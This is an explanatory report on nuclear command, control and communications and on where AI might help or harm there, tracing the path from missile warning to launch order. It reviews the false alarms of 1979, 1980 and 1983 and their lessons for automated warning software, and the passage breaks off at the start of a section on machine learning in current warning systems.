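# Using AI to make nuclear warning, decision and launch-order systems safer

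## How a missile warning becomes a decision and an order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures and equipment that links a state's warning sensors to its leaders, and its leaders to its nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has one in some form. It must detect a real attack, avoid acting on a false alarm, and deliver an order only when someone with the authority has given it. General Anthony Cotton led United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters that runs American nuclear forces, until late 2025. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes him describing the job as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic, and knowing when to stop.

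Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate that the American system is made up of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of them left over from the Cold War and many also used by conventional forces. The Pentagon is now replacing much of this equipment, so the place of artificial intelligence in it has become a practical question. Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI at all. By 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Where such software might help or do harm depends on what happens between a launch and an order.

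### From launch to order

The process starts with American satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, usually within a minute or so of launch, once the missile has climbed above any cloud. Computers on the ground fit a path to the moving hot spot and estimate where the missile came from and roughly where it is going. This works only while the engines burn, which is the first three to five minutes for a long-range missile. After that, the warheads coast through space and are too cold for these sensors to detect.

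Large, fixed ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain take over from there. They send out radio pulses and time the echoes, so they can track objects that give off no heat, count them and predict where they will land. But they cannot detect anything below their horizon, and a missile fired from the middle of Russia can take ten minutes or more to rise above it.

The United States wants both kinds of evidence before it concludes that it is under attack. Under this rule, called dual phenomenology, two types of sensor that rely on different physics must report the same event. Sunlight on a cloud might fool an infrared sensor, and a flock of birds or a rising moon might fool a radar, but nothing harmless should fool both in the same place at the same time. Saltini and colleagues describe the rule as a strict condition for any alert. In practice, officers cannot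 wait for the radars before doing anything, and in past false alarms they began to confer on much less evidence.

The reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Its crew has a few minutes to decide whether the sensors are working properly and how confident it is that North America is under attack. The software that brings the feeds together is the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, and it does a good deal of the arithmetic: trajectory, predicted impact point and time to impact for each weapon. "Tactical" here means that missiles have already left the ground. Strategic warning, in the usual vocabulary, is notice from intelligence that an attack may be coming before anyone has launched. (Saltini and colleagues file launch detection under strategic warning, which can confuse a reader who moves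 between sources.)

If the threat looks real, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon sets up a conference call that eventually includes the president. Senior commanders describe the attack, and the commander of STRATCOM explains the response options, which staff prepared long before. A military aide who travels with the president carries a summary of them. The president may choose one, ask for something else or do nothing. Advisers may object, but the president has sole authority and no one on the call can veto the decision.

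Next, an officer in the command centre authenticates the president by reading out a challenge, which the president answers with a code from a card. This proves who is speaking, but it doesn't test whether the decision is good or whether the warning behind it was true.

The command centre then composes an emergency action message, a short coded text that specifies which plan the forces should carry out and when, and includes the means to unlock their weapons. Saltini and colleagues mention pre-programmed systems that already help by composing the authenticated message quickly once a person has decided. The message goes out by several routes at once in case an attack has destroyed some of them. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites reach submarines underwater, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay orders if the ground stations are gone.

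Finally, the crews carry out the order. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe, enter the unlocking code and turn their keys together. Their missiles launch within a minute or two. A submarine crew needs about 15 minutes to launch. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and a commander can call them back on the way, which is impossible with missiles.

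### How little time is left

The United States publishes no official timetable for these steps. The figures below are rounded estimates, in minutes after launch, consistent with public accounts by former officers. Actual times would vary with the launch point and the target.

| Event | Land-based missile, about 30 minutes' flight | Submarine missile fired from nearby, about 12 minutes' flight |
|---|---|---|
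| Satellites report a launch | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| NORAD gives a first assessment | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| The president joins the conference | 7–10 | 5–6 |
| Radar confirms the attack | 10–15 | 4–6 |
| Last moment to decide, if silo missiles are to escape | about 25 | about 7 |
| First warheads land | 30 | 12 |

The times in the fifth row are calculated backwards from impact. Authenticating the order and writing the message take a minute or two, the crews need another minute or two, and the missiles need a little time to clear their silos, so the president has to decide about five minutes before impact. In a land-based attack, the president would have ten to fifteen minutes after the radars confirm it, and the briefing uses up part of that. If the attack comes from a submarine close to the coast, there may be a minute or two, and a slow telephone connection could use up all of it. The TWZ magazine article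 *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) gives the president "at best tens of minutes, if not substantially less", which is consistent with both columns.

In the land-based case, the satellites have reported by the second minute, but waiting for radar, the second sensor, then takes perhaps ten of the twenty-five minutes available. A president could have more time to think by relying on the satellites alone, but would then be deciding on weaker evidence. Much of the interest in AI at this stage comes from the hope that it could provide a trustworthy answer sooner, so that the president would not have to choose between more time and better evidence.

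The deadline comes from choosing to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive. Some writers use "launch on warning" for the same thing or for a slightly earlier launch. The United States might launch this early because Russia and China know where its missile silos are and could destroy the missiles in them. Submarines at sea would survive, so a president who relied on them could wait until the first explosions, or for days. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, likewise says that some cases would allow only a few minutes for a decision and others days or weeks. The United States keeps launch under attack as an option but does not say that it would use it.

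Russia's system has the same outline, with modern ground radars around its borders, but it has only a handful of early-warning satellites, and for a time in the mid-2010s it had none that worked. A Russian leader may therefore learn of an attack later than an American leader would, and from radar alone. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for nuclear communications, but how the three would share a decision is not publicly known.

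China long went without fast warning, kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike. That is changing. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military describe new infrared satellites, large radars and a move towards launching before incoming warheads land, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a warning system. Saltini and colleagues add that China can install new technology more quickly because it has little Cold War hardware to work around. Outsiders know very little about China's procedures, including who would assess a warning and how long they would have.

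### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never detonate or launch otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never requirement. Its two halves conflict because nearly every safeguard can fail in a way that blocks an authorized launch. A code that keeps a rogue officer from launching will also stop a loyal crew if it arrives garbled. Giving field commanders launch authority would make a real order more likely to get through after Washington is destroyed, but it would also increase the number of people who could start a war by mistake.

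Warning sensors face the same conflict, and here it can be put in numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in some period each of two sensor types has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an attack that is not happening, and a 1 in 100 chance of missing one that is. If either report is enough to sound the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 2 in 1,000 and the chance of a missed attack is 1 in 10,000. If the rule demands both reports, the chance of a false alarm falls to

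0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, while the chance of missing a real attack rises to

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 in 100. Dual phenomenology accepts more risk of a missed attack in return for far fewer false ones. For a country with submarines at sea that is a sensible bargain, since a missed warning costs it some missiles and a false one could cost everything.

All of this holds only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose one computer handles both feeds and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing the same false attack in each. The chance of a false alarm is then a little over 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the calculated figure, and would still be 1 in 10,000 if the sensors were perfect. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats safeguards that were supposed to be separate. Designers of any new software that merges data from many sensors have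 to account for this possibility, however accurate the software is on average.

### People as part of the machinery

Accident researchers call a system socio-technical when its safety depends on people and procedures as much as on machines. NC3 fits this description. According to Saltini and colleagues, Pentagon doctrine lists the system's five elements as personnel, procedures and processes, facilities, equipment, and communications.

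People in the warning system make judgments that would be hard to write into a specification. A sensor can detect something hot rising from a certain place, but deciding whether it is an attack requires context. During past false alarms, officers have asked questions such as whether the other side had announced a test, whether relations were calm the day before, and why a country would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. People also make mistakes, such as loading the wrong tape, misreading a display, or believing a false warning because the machine has been reliable in the past. Changing the software changes what the people working with it notice and check, and testing the software alone will not reveal that effect.

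The word "AI" needs care because it covers two quite different kinds of program. A rules-based system follows instructions that people wrote. For example, it might report a launch if a heat source is brighter than a set value, lasts longer than a set time and moves along a ballistic path. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, give aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants as examples of such systems. In machine learning, engineers give a program many recordings of launches and of other things, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. No one writes the rule down, and with a large model it may be impossible to say afterwards what the rule was. The large language models behind today's chatbots are one kind of machine learning.

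Both kinds of program can fail abruptly in conditions their makers did not foresee, such as a case no rule covers in a rules-based program or one unlike the training data in a learned program. Hruby and Miller note that an enemy can also make a learned program fail by corrupting its data or crafting inputs to deceive it. Engineers have plenty of recordings of missile launches to train a model on, but very few of warning systems breaking down and none of a nuclear attack on the United States. They have to simulate the missing data, so the model learns their assumptions about what an attack would look like.

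People can read the rules in a rules-based program and argue about them before anyone depends on it. This matters more than determinism, the property that Mishra and Reiner write nuclear planners have preferred, in which the same input always produces the same output. A trained model whose parameters are fixed can also be deterministic and still be wrong for reasons that no one can trace. Saltini (2023) makes a similar distinction in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. She writes that rules-based programs have been part of NC3 since the Cold War and do well where inputs are predictable, while deep learning brings a larger set of problems because its workings are opaque.

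How much a program may do without a person does not depend on how it was made. With a human in the loop, the program cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene. For example, a program that picks the route for an emergency action message could propose a route and wait for approval, send the message while an operator watches, or send it with no operator there.

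But a person may be formally in the loop and still contribute very little. At a 2025 panel that TWZ reported on, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI should choose the safest route for an order, because a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. He also insisted on a human in the loop to catch corrupted data. If operators cannot judge the routes, it is hard to see what their approval of one would add.

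### What is publicly known about AI in the system now

Rules-based software has been in use for decades. Mishra and Reiner report that missile-warning systems rely on it to identify a launch and its path, and that human operators then check the result. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026) still describes the American warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming data. Mishra and Reiner's most specific example of something newer is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Their source is a 2021 press report, and they do not say what part, if any, Pathfinder plays in assessing a nuclear attack.

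The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) is based on a February 2025 workshop of 30 people from government, research institutes and universities. They agreed that early warning and signal processing already use AI. Most of it is what they called "classic AI", which follows rules, for instance to combine warning data from several command centres. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text and images. They knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3 or for comparing it with simpler remedies. Other changes might bring several of the hoped-for benefits, especially more time to decide, at less risk. They also noted that much of the current equipment is too old to run modern AI.

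The participants sorted possible uses by risk and put early warning among the low-stakes ones, reasoning that rules-based software only merges data there. This seems to understate the risk, because the best-known nuclear false alarms began in early warning, some of them in ordinary software and hardware that used no machine learning.

Published accounts contradict each other on whether AI is entering NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, since Shanahan can hardly mean the rules-based programs that everyone agrees are already there. But in its 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM also referred to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear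 systems architecture", which reads like an intention. Saltini and colleagues' evidence is thin too. They rely on agreements between AI companies and the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, but those agreements concern research and testing, not warning or launch orders. They also expect AI in a new Navy data link, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer does not mention it. They explain that they have to guess because large parts of the system are secret.

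STRATCOM has said more about what it wants AI to do than about specific programs. In November 2024 Cotton said that he wanted to be able to offer a president options in a couple of minutes where it might now take a couple of hours, and that AI could help by sorting intelligence and tracking the state of his forces. He denied that STRATCOM had, or would ever have, a machine like the one that nearly starts a war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In its 2025 statement, STRATCOM promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The promise is broad because it covers "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out, but it includes no test for which actions are critical. It is therefore unclear whether it covers the software that, according to Saltini and colleagues, already raises an alert by itself when sensor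 data cross a preset threshold.

Admiral Richard Correll took over STRATCOM in December 2025. Its duties include running the NC3 enterprise and assessing missile threats, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026 he spoke of modernising NC3 and of integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these separately, so the remark does not establish that AI is being integrated into NC3. In another speech that month he focused on adversaries' AI, saying it could speed up their cyberattacks and targeting and so leave less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026).

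Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in a 2024 article that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks (2026), they said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear work continued, such as defending NC3 networks against cyberattack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an essay from the same month, has a much more alarmed tone and presents the technology's arrival in the nuclear arsenal as almost inevitable.

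Scharre and Depp's description fits the public evidence better, at least for the formal nuclear system. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because Shanahan mainly worries about software outside that system. An intelligence summary or a conventional targeting tool that uses AI can shape what a president hears in the conference, and the people on the call may not know that it did.

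## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Around 1980, officers in the American warning system conferred about possible missile launches several times a day. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these conferences over an eighteen-month period. They were investigating two false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

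There were three kinds of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts decided whether a detection could be a threat. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect aircraft and command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

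| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences all came after a sensor detected something real, or after technicians changed how a sensor was positioned or set up. The satellites matched each heat source against recordings of Soviet missiles, but other things in the air and on the ground can look similar. A sensor sensitive enough to miss no launch will also pick up many of these. Even the 147 more worrying detections averaged one every few days.

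False data from the computers and communication lines were much rarer. NORAD's spokesmen guessed at two or three cases a year, but they had kept no records before June 1980. Such data caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two concerned real objects: a spent rocket body falling out of orbit in October 1979, and a Soviet training launch in March 1980 in which one missile seemed for a time to be heading for the United States.

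*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. That listing is probably wrong, because a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the incident below that level.

At the time of both American false alarms, four command posts received warning data: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, reported directly to all four. NORAD also analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three, so their officers could compare those results with some of the original reports.

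### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, although the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they were designed to do in a real attack. In a memorandum in the declassified file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter that a test scenario had entered the computer system behind NORAD's warning display.

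At first, NORAD's staff could not tell that the warning was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon command centre called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), it left without the president or the defense secretary.

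Doubts arose within a minute. Officers at SAC and in the Pentagon checked the direct sensor data and found no sign of the missiles shown on NORAD's display, and NORAD's crew noticed the same mismatch. Brown wrote that the conference had judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the test data first appeared, and that the data ran for three minutes. The two figures may measure different intervals.

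The accounts also disagree about how far the alert went. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives a similar account. Brown was writing within two weeks and could ask the commands what they had done, which favours his version, but he also had good reason to reassure the president.

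The best-known story about that day is harder to believe. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. In Gates's account, Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, reported 250 missiles, then 2,200 in a second call, and called a third time to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. All this would be hard to fit into eight minutes. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 seems a better match. It began at 2:26 in the morning, and a later posting by the National Security Archive quotes Odom as saying that he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie". The figure of 2,200 also resembles the numbers on the June displays, which were mostly twos and zeroes. Gates may have attached a real call to the wrong incident.

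Investigators never established exactly how the test data reached the live display. According to the National Security Archive, the software was already being used to test NORAD's new computers when this happened. The Archive therefore calls the popular account, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that account. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

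A machine-learning classifier might well have accepted the false attack as real. The people who wrote the test scenario had tried to imitate a large Soviet strike. The classifier's training examples of an attack would also have been simulations, so the test data could have resembled them more closely than a real attack would. A program that raised a flag when either NORAD's display or the direct sensor feeds showed hundreds of missiles and the other showed none would have done better, but that is a simple rule, which the officers applied themselves in about a minute.

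A label showing where the data came from would have dealt with the cause. In a modern version, each sensor would sign its reports with a secret digital key. Exercise software would not have the key, so it could not produce a valid signature, however realistic its simulated missiles were. The displays would mark any report without a valid signature as unverified. Public documents do not show whether the current American system works this way.

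Two smaller incidents in March 1980 show what such a label has to withstand. The papers are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, during a test at a Pave Paws radar that had not yet entered service, the site's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a satellite test, an operator at the ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. (One memorandum blames the operator in Australia and another blames the person in Colorado who gave the instruction.)

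Everyone involved on 6 March knew at once what had happened, because the organisers had told all participants about the test 72 hours in advance, lights at NORAD showed that a test was under way, and the command posts were already on an open voice line. This information reached people by a different route from the data, so the wrong switch setting did not affect it.

The sensor itself would therefore have to sign the data, so that a later switch could not change the signature. Software that merged several reports into one track would have to mark the result as an exercise if any input came from an exercise. But the displays should still show unsigned data, because a fault could remove the signature from a real report, and hiding that report could cause operators to miss an attack.

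### A faulty chip, June 1980

The false alarms of summer 1980 arose later in the warning chain, in a communications device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. The sensors had detected no attack, and NORAD's computers had correctly reported none. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

NORAD sent these messages continuously so the other posts could tell the lines were working. When there was no alarm, the messages used the same format as for a real attack, with zeroes where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeroes with twos at random, in different parts of the message and for different recipients.

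In the first of three incidents, on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The number vanished before anyone acted. Brown described all three incidents to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The timeline below combines his account of 3 June with Hart and Goldwater's.

| Time after the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles |
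| 18 seconds | The number rises, soon reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| Next few minutes | The screen clears; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from long-range radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
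| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers had telephoned NORAD after the first display and learned that it had no sign of a launch. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a later note to the president, the defense secretary said that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater give three grounds for judging the alert false: the sensors had reported nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. If every post had received the same false picture, as happened in November 1979, the last of these clues would have been missing.

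The alert still went on for half an hour while officers looked for the source. By then they were convinced that the data were false, and the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew it. But this kind of conference also set off protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. The National Security Archive found the reason for the flight mysterious, although Brown had explained that the procedure called for it once a threat assessment conference had begun.

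NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in their 3 June configuration while they were still connected to the other command posts. It had also installed software to catch any repeat. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, and the new software did not catch it in time. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon and its alternate showed different numbers, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. A separate test system would have let NORAD look for the fault without sending false attack warnings to SAC.

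GAO's auditors blamed the false alarm on a lack of adequate software checks on outgoing messages. Without those checks, any similar fault could have had the same effect, so this explanation is more useful than the usual one, a faulty 46-cent chip, even if the chip was at fault. Engineers from Ford Aerospace, a NORAD contractor, identified the chip as the cause, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again under test.

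Engineers knew such checks well by 1980. The simplest is a parity bit, an extra bit that the sender adds to each digit to make the total number of ones even. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010, so the fault amounted to changing a single bit. If the chip turns a 0 into a 2 after the sender has added the parity bit, the total becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message.

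A cyclic redundancy check covers the whole message. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a form of arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares. With a 16-bit remainder, a randomly garbled message would pass about once in

2¹⁶ = 65,536

attempts. The sender has to compute the check before the message reaches the faulty part, though. If the chip had changed the zeroes first, the device would have attached a perfectly valid check to a false count. NORAD therefore also needed to compare the outgoing message with the original result from its main computer.

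AI adds little here. A program trained to assess attacks using NORAD's sensor data would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was downstream of that data. One placed at SAC might have detected the strange jumps in the numbers, much as the officers did, but it could only have inferred an error that a parity bit detects with certainty. Ordinary software isn't always reliable either, as the failed repair of 6 June showed. Its advantage is that engineers could work out which errors a check would miss and test it against them.

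### The repairs and what they changed

NORAD first switched to a backup computer that used different hardware and software. Its engineers then added programs to track each message throughout its preparation and confirm that the output matched the input. A consulting firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, helped design the cyclic redundancy check. The line-testing message got its own format with no space for missile numbers, so a stray digit could no longer turn it into an attack report. Air Force technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected errors they found.

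Before June, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Afterward, it had a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. GAO adds that all such messages had to be released by NORAD's commander. The command posts also kept special voice circuits open so that they could compare displays quickly.

SAC's duty officer had been under instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. SAC changed this rule so that, in most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the reports arriving directly from the sensors. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), describes the new rule as waiting for either a sufficient statement of confidence from NORAD or direct sensor data.

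SAC's new rule, which required crews to wait for a second report in most conditions, was probably the most important of the repairs because it did not depend on finding the cause of the next fault. It did add some delay. Hart and Goldwater defended the bomber alerts as prudent because the aircraft would have so few minutes to escape a real attack, and a crew that waits for a second report may lose one of those minutes.

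In response to the November 1979 false alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs with its own computers, at a cost of $16 million. NORAD staff had asked for an isolated test computer before the alarm, but their superiors had refused for lack of money. GAO's auditors expected the centre to prevent similar accidents, since programmers would no longer test software on the live system.

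The two investigations differed over the deeper causes. Hart and Goldwater complained that the government bought warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and that an upgrade took five to seven years. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and missing checks, and the wider problems of NORAD's computer programme on divided management and an order to use standard military computers that were inadequate for the work. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, and was five years late.

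Hart and Goldwater also wanted one commander to manage the missile-warning equipment, which several Air Force commands then shared. But they recommended keeping the people who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who decide how to respond. The officers they consulted agreed, although nobody had studied the question closely. The same separation would be sensible for software, because a program that both judged the warning and ranked the responses could make the same mistake in two decisions that are supposed to be checks on each other.

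Accounts also differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater said the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO's auditors thought the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 they told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The documents support the senators' narrower claim, since nobody called a missile attack conference or proposed a launch. But this was peacetime, and each false warning lasted only minutes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that a false alarm during a crisis, or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test, could have gone much worse.

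After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In a memorandum to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. The State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshal Shulman, thought the Soviets had a fair point, and he worried about American complacency.

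The repairs seem to have limited the effects of faults without ending them. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* summarises GAO's testimony that false events had not stopped by 1985 and that the system still used incompatible computers. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures. This would be expected if the comparison rule was working, but it is weak evidence because the public record of later failures is so incomplete.

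Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of stray data. Neither concern is resolved in the published papers. Both apply to any new software whose first mistakes are harmless, because its operators may learn to discount it.

### Sunlight and Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

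The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with infrared light that the sensors really did detect. The sensors belonged to Oko, a satellite network that had entered service only the year before. Its satellites followed elongated orbits and watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space instead of the bright ground. According to the generally accepted explanation, the sun, high clouds and one of the satellites lined up that night so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

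There is nothing like Brown's memoranda or the Senate report for the 1983 alarm, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and a few others gave after the Soviet Union fell. Petrov was the duty officer at Oko's control centre near Moscow. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile from an American base and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. UPI (2019) describes the missiles as Minutemen, the main American land-based type.

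Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile's exhaust. Ground radars had detected nothing, but they could not yet have detected real missiles, so he had to wait about 15 minutes to be sure. According to public accounts, the warning did not cause Soviet leaders to hold a conference or any nuclear force to go on alert, though Soviet records might show otherwise.

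Accounts conflict most over what Petrov prevented. His job was to assess the warning and report his judgment, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Russian officials have since said that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from other sensors. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) makes the strongest claim, that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. In some accounts the computer had already sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov's telephone call would have corrected a warning his superiors could see, while in others almost everything depended on what he told them.

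His explanation of his reasons also varies between accounts. He said that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and that he had no confirmation. He also said that he was never certain and put the odds at about even. His decision sounds like careful deduction in some interviews and a hunch in others. His superiors reportedly praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log.

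It is fair to credit him with keeping a high-confidence false warning from reaching his superiors with an officer's endorsement at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and an American intelligence review, quoted by The World, later concluded that relations might have been "on a hair trigger". Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported the attack as real.

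The safeguards from the American cases would not have helped in 1983. A signature would have confirmed that the data came from a working satellite, and an error check would have confirmed that they arrived intact, but the error was in how the data were interpreted. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts a similar error in October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported dozens of missiles. In 1995 Russian radar operators faced the same difficulty with a Norwegian research rocket.

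A learned model would have had the same weakness as Oko's software. Its trainers would have had only the satellites' recordings from a short time in service, which probably did not include this alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. The model might still have given its wrong answer a high confidence score. Engineers can try to make a model flag inputs unlike its training data, but they would have to test that flag too, against conditions they had not thought of.

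Two simpler remedies were available, but only once someone understood the problem, so neither would have stopped the first such alarm. The positions of the sun and the satellites are predictable years ahead, so software could lower its confidence in a detection whenever sunlight was likely to reflect toward a satellite from above a missile field. A second satellite watching from a different direction would also help, since a reflection that reaches one is unlikely to reach the other. Soviet engineers reportedly chose the second remedy, using a satellite in geostationary orbit as a cross-check.

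It would be risky to turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule. A program that dismissed any warning of five missiles would have been right that night, but a small first strike on the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same. Unlike a classifier, Petrov knew something about how the system had been built and was willing to doubt its high reliability rating. Later experiments on automation bias suggest that not every officer would have doubted it.

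The case for machine learning is stronger for the routine detections that took up much of the American officers' time. Many of the 3,703 routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater reported were set off by harmless heat sources that resembled a missile, and each left a recording from which a program could learn. A better filter might have prevented some of those conferences and left the officers more attention for the 147 that mattered. How far anyone could trust the alarms it let through is a separate question, because real attacks are so rare.

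## Machine learning in today's missile-warning systems

The United States Space Force, which has run the country's warning satellites since its creation in 2019, has paid for a machine-learning filter of a kind that might have spared officers many of their routine conferences in 1980. It has also begun to replace the ground software that turns satellite images into warnings, and the developer of the new software says it uses AI throughout. The filter has one published test result, from a trial on recorded data, but there are only general claims of improvement for the new ground software.

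### From pixels to a warning message

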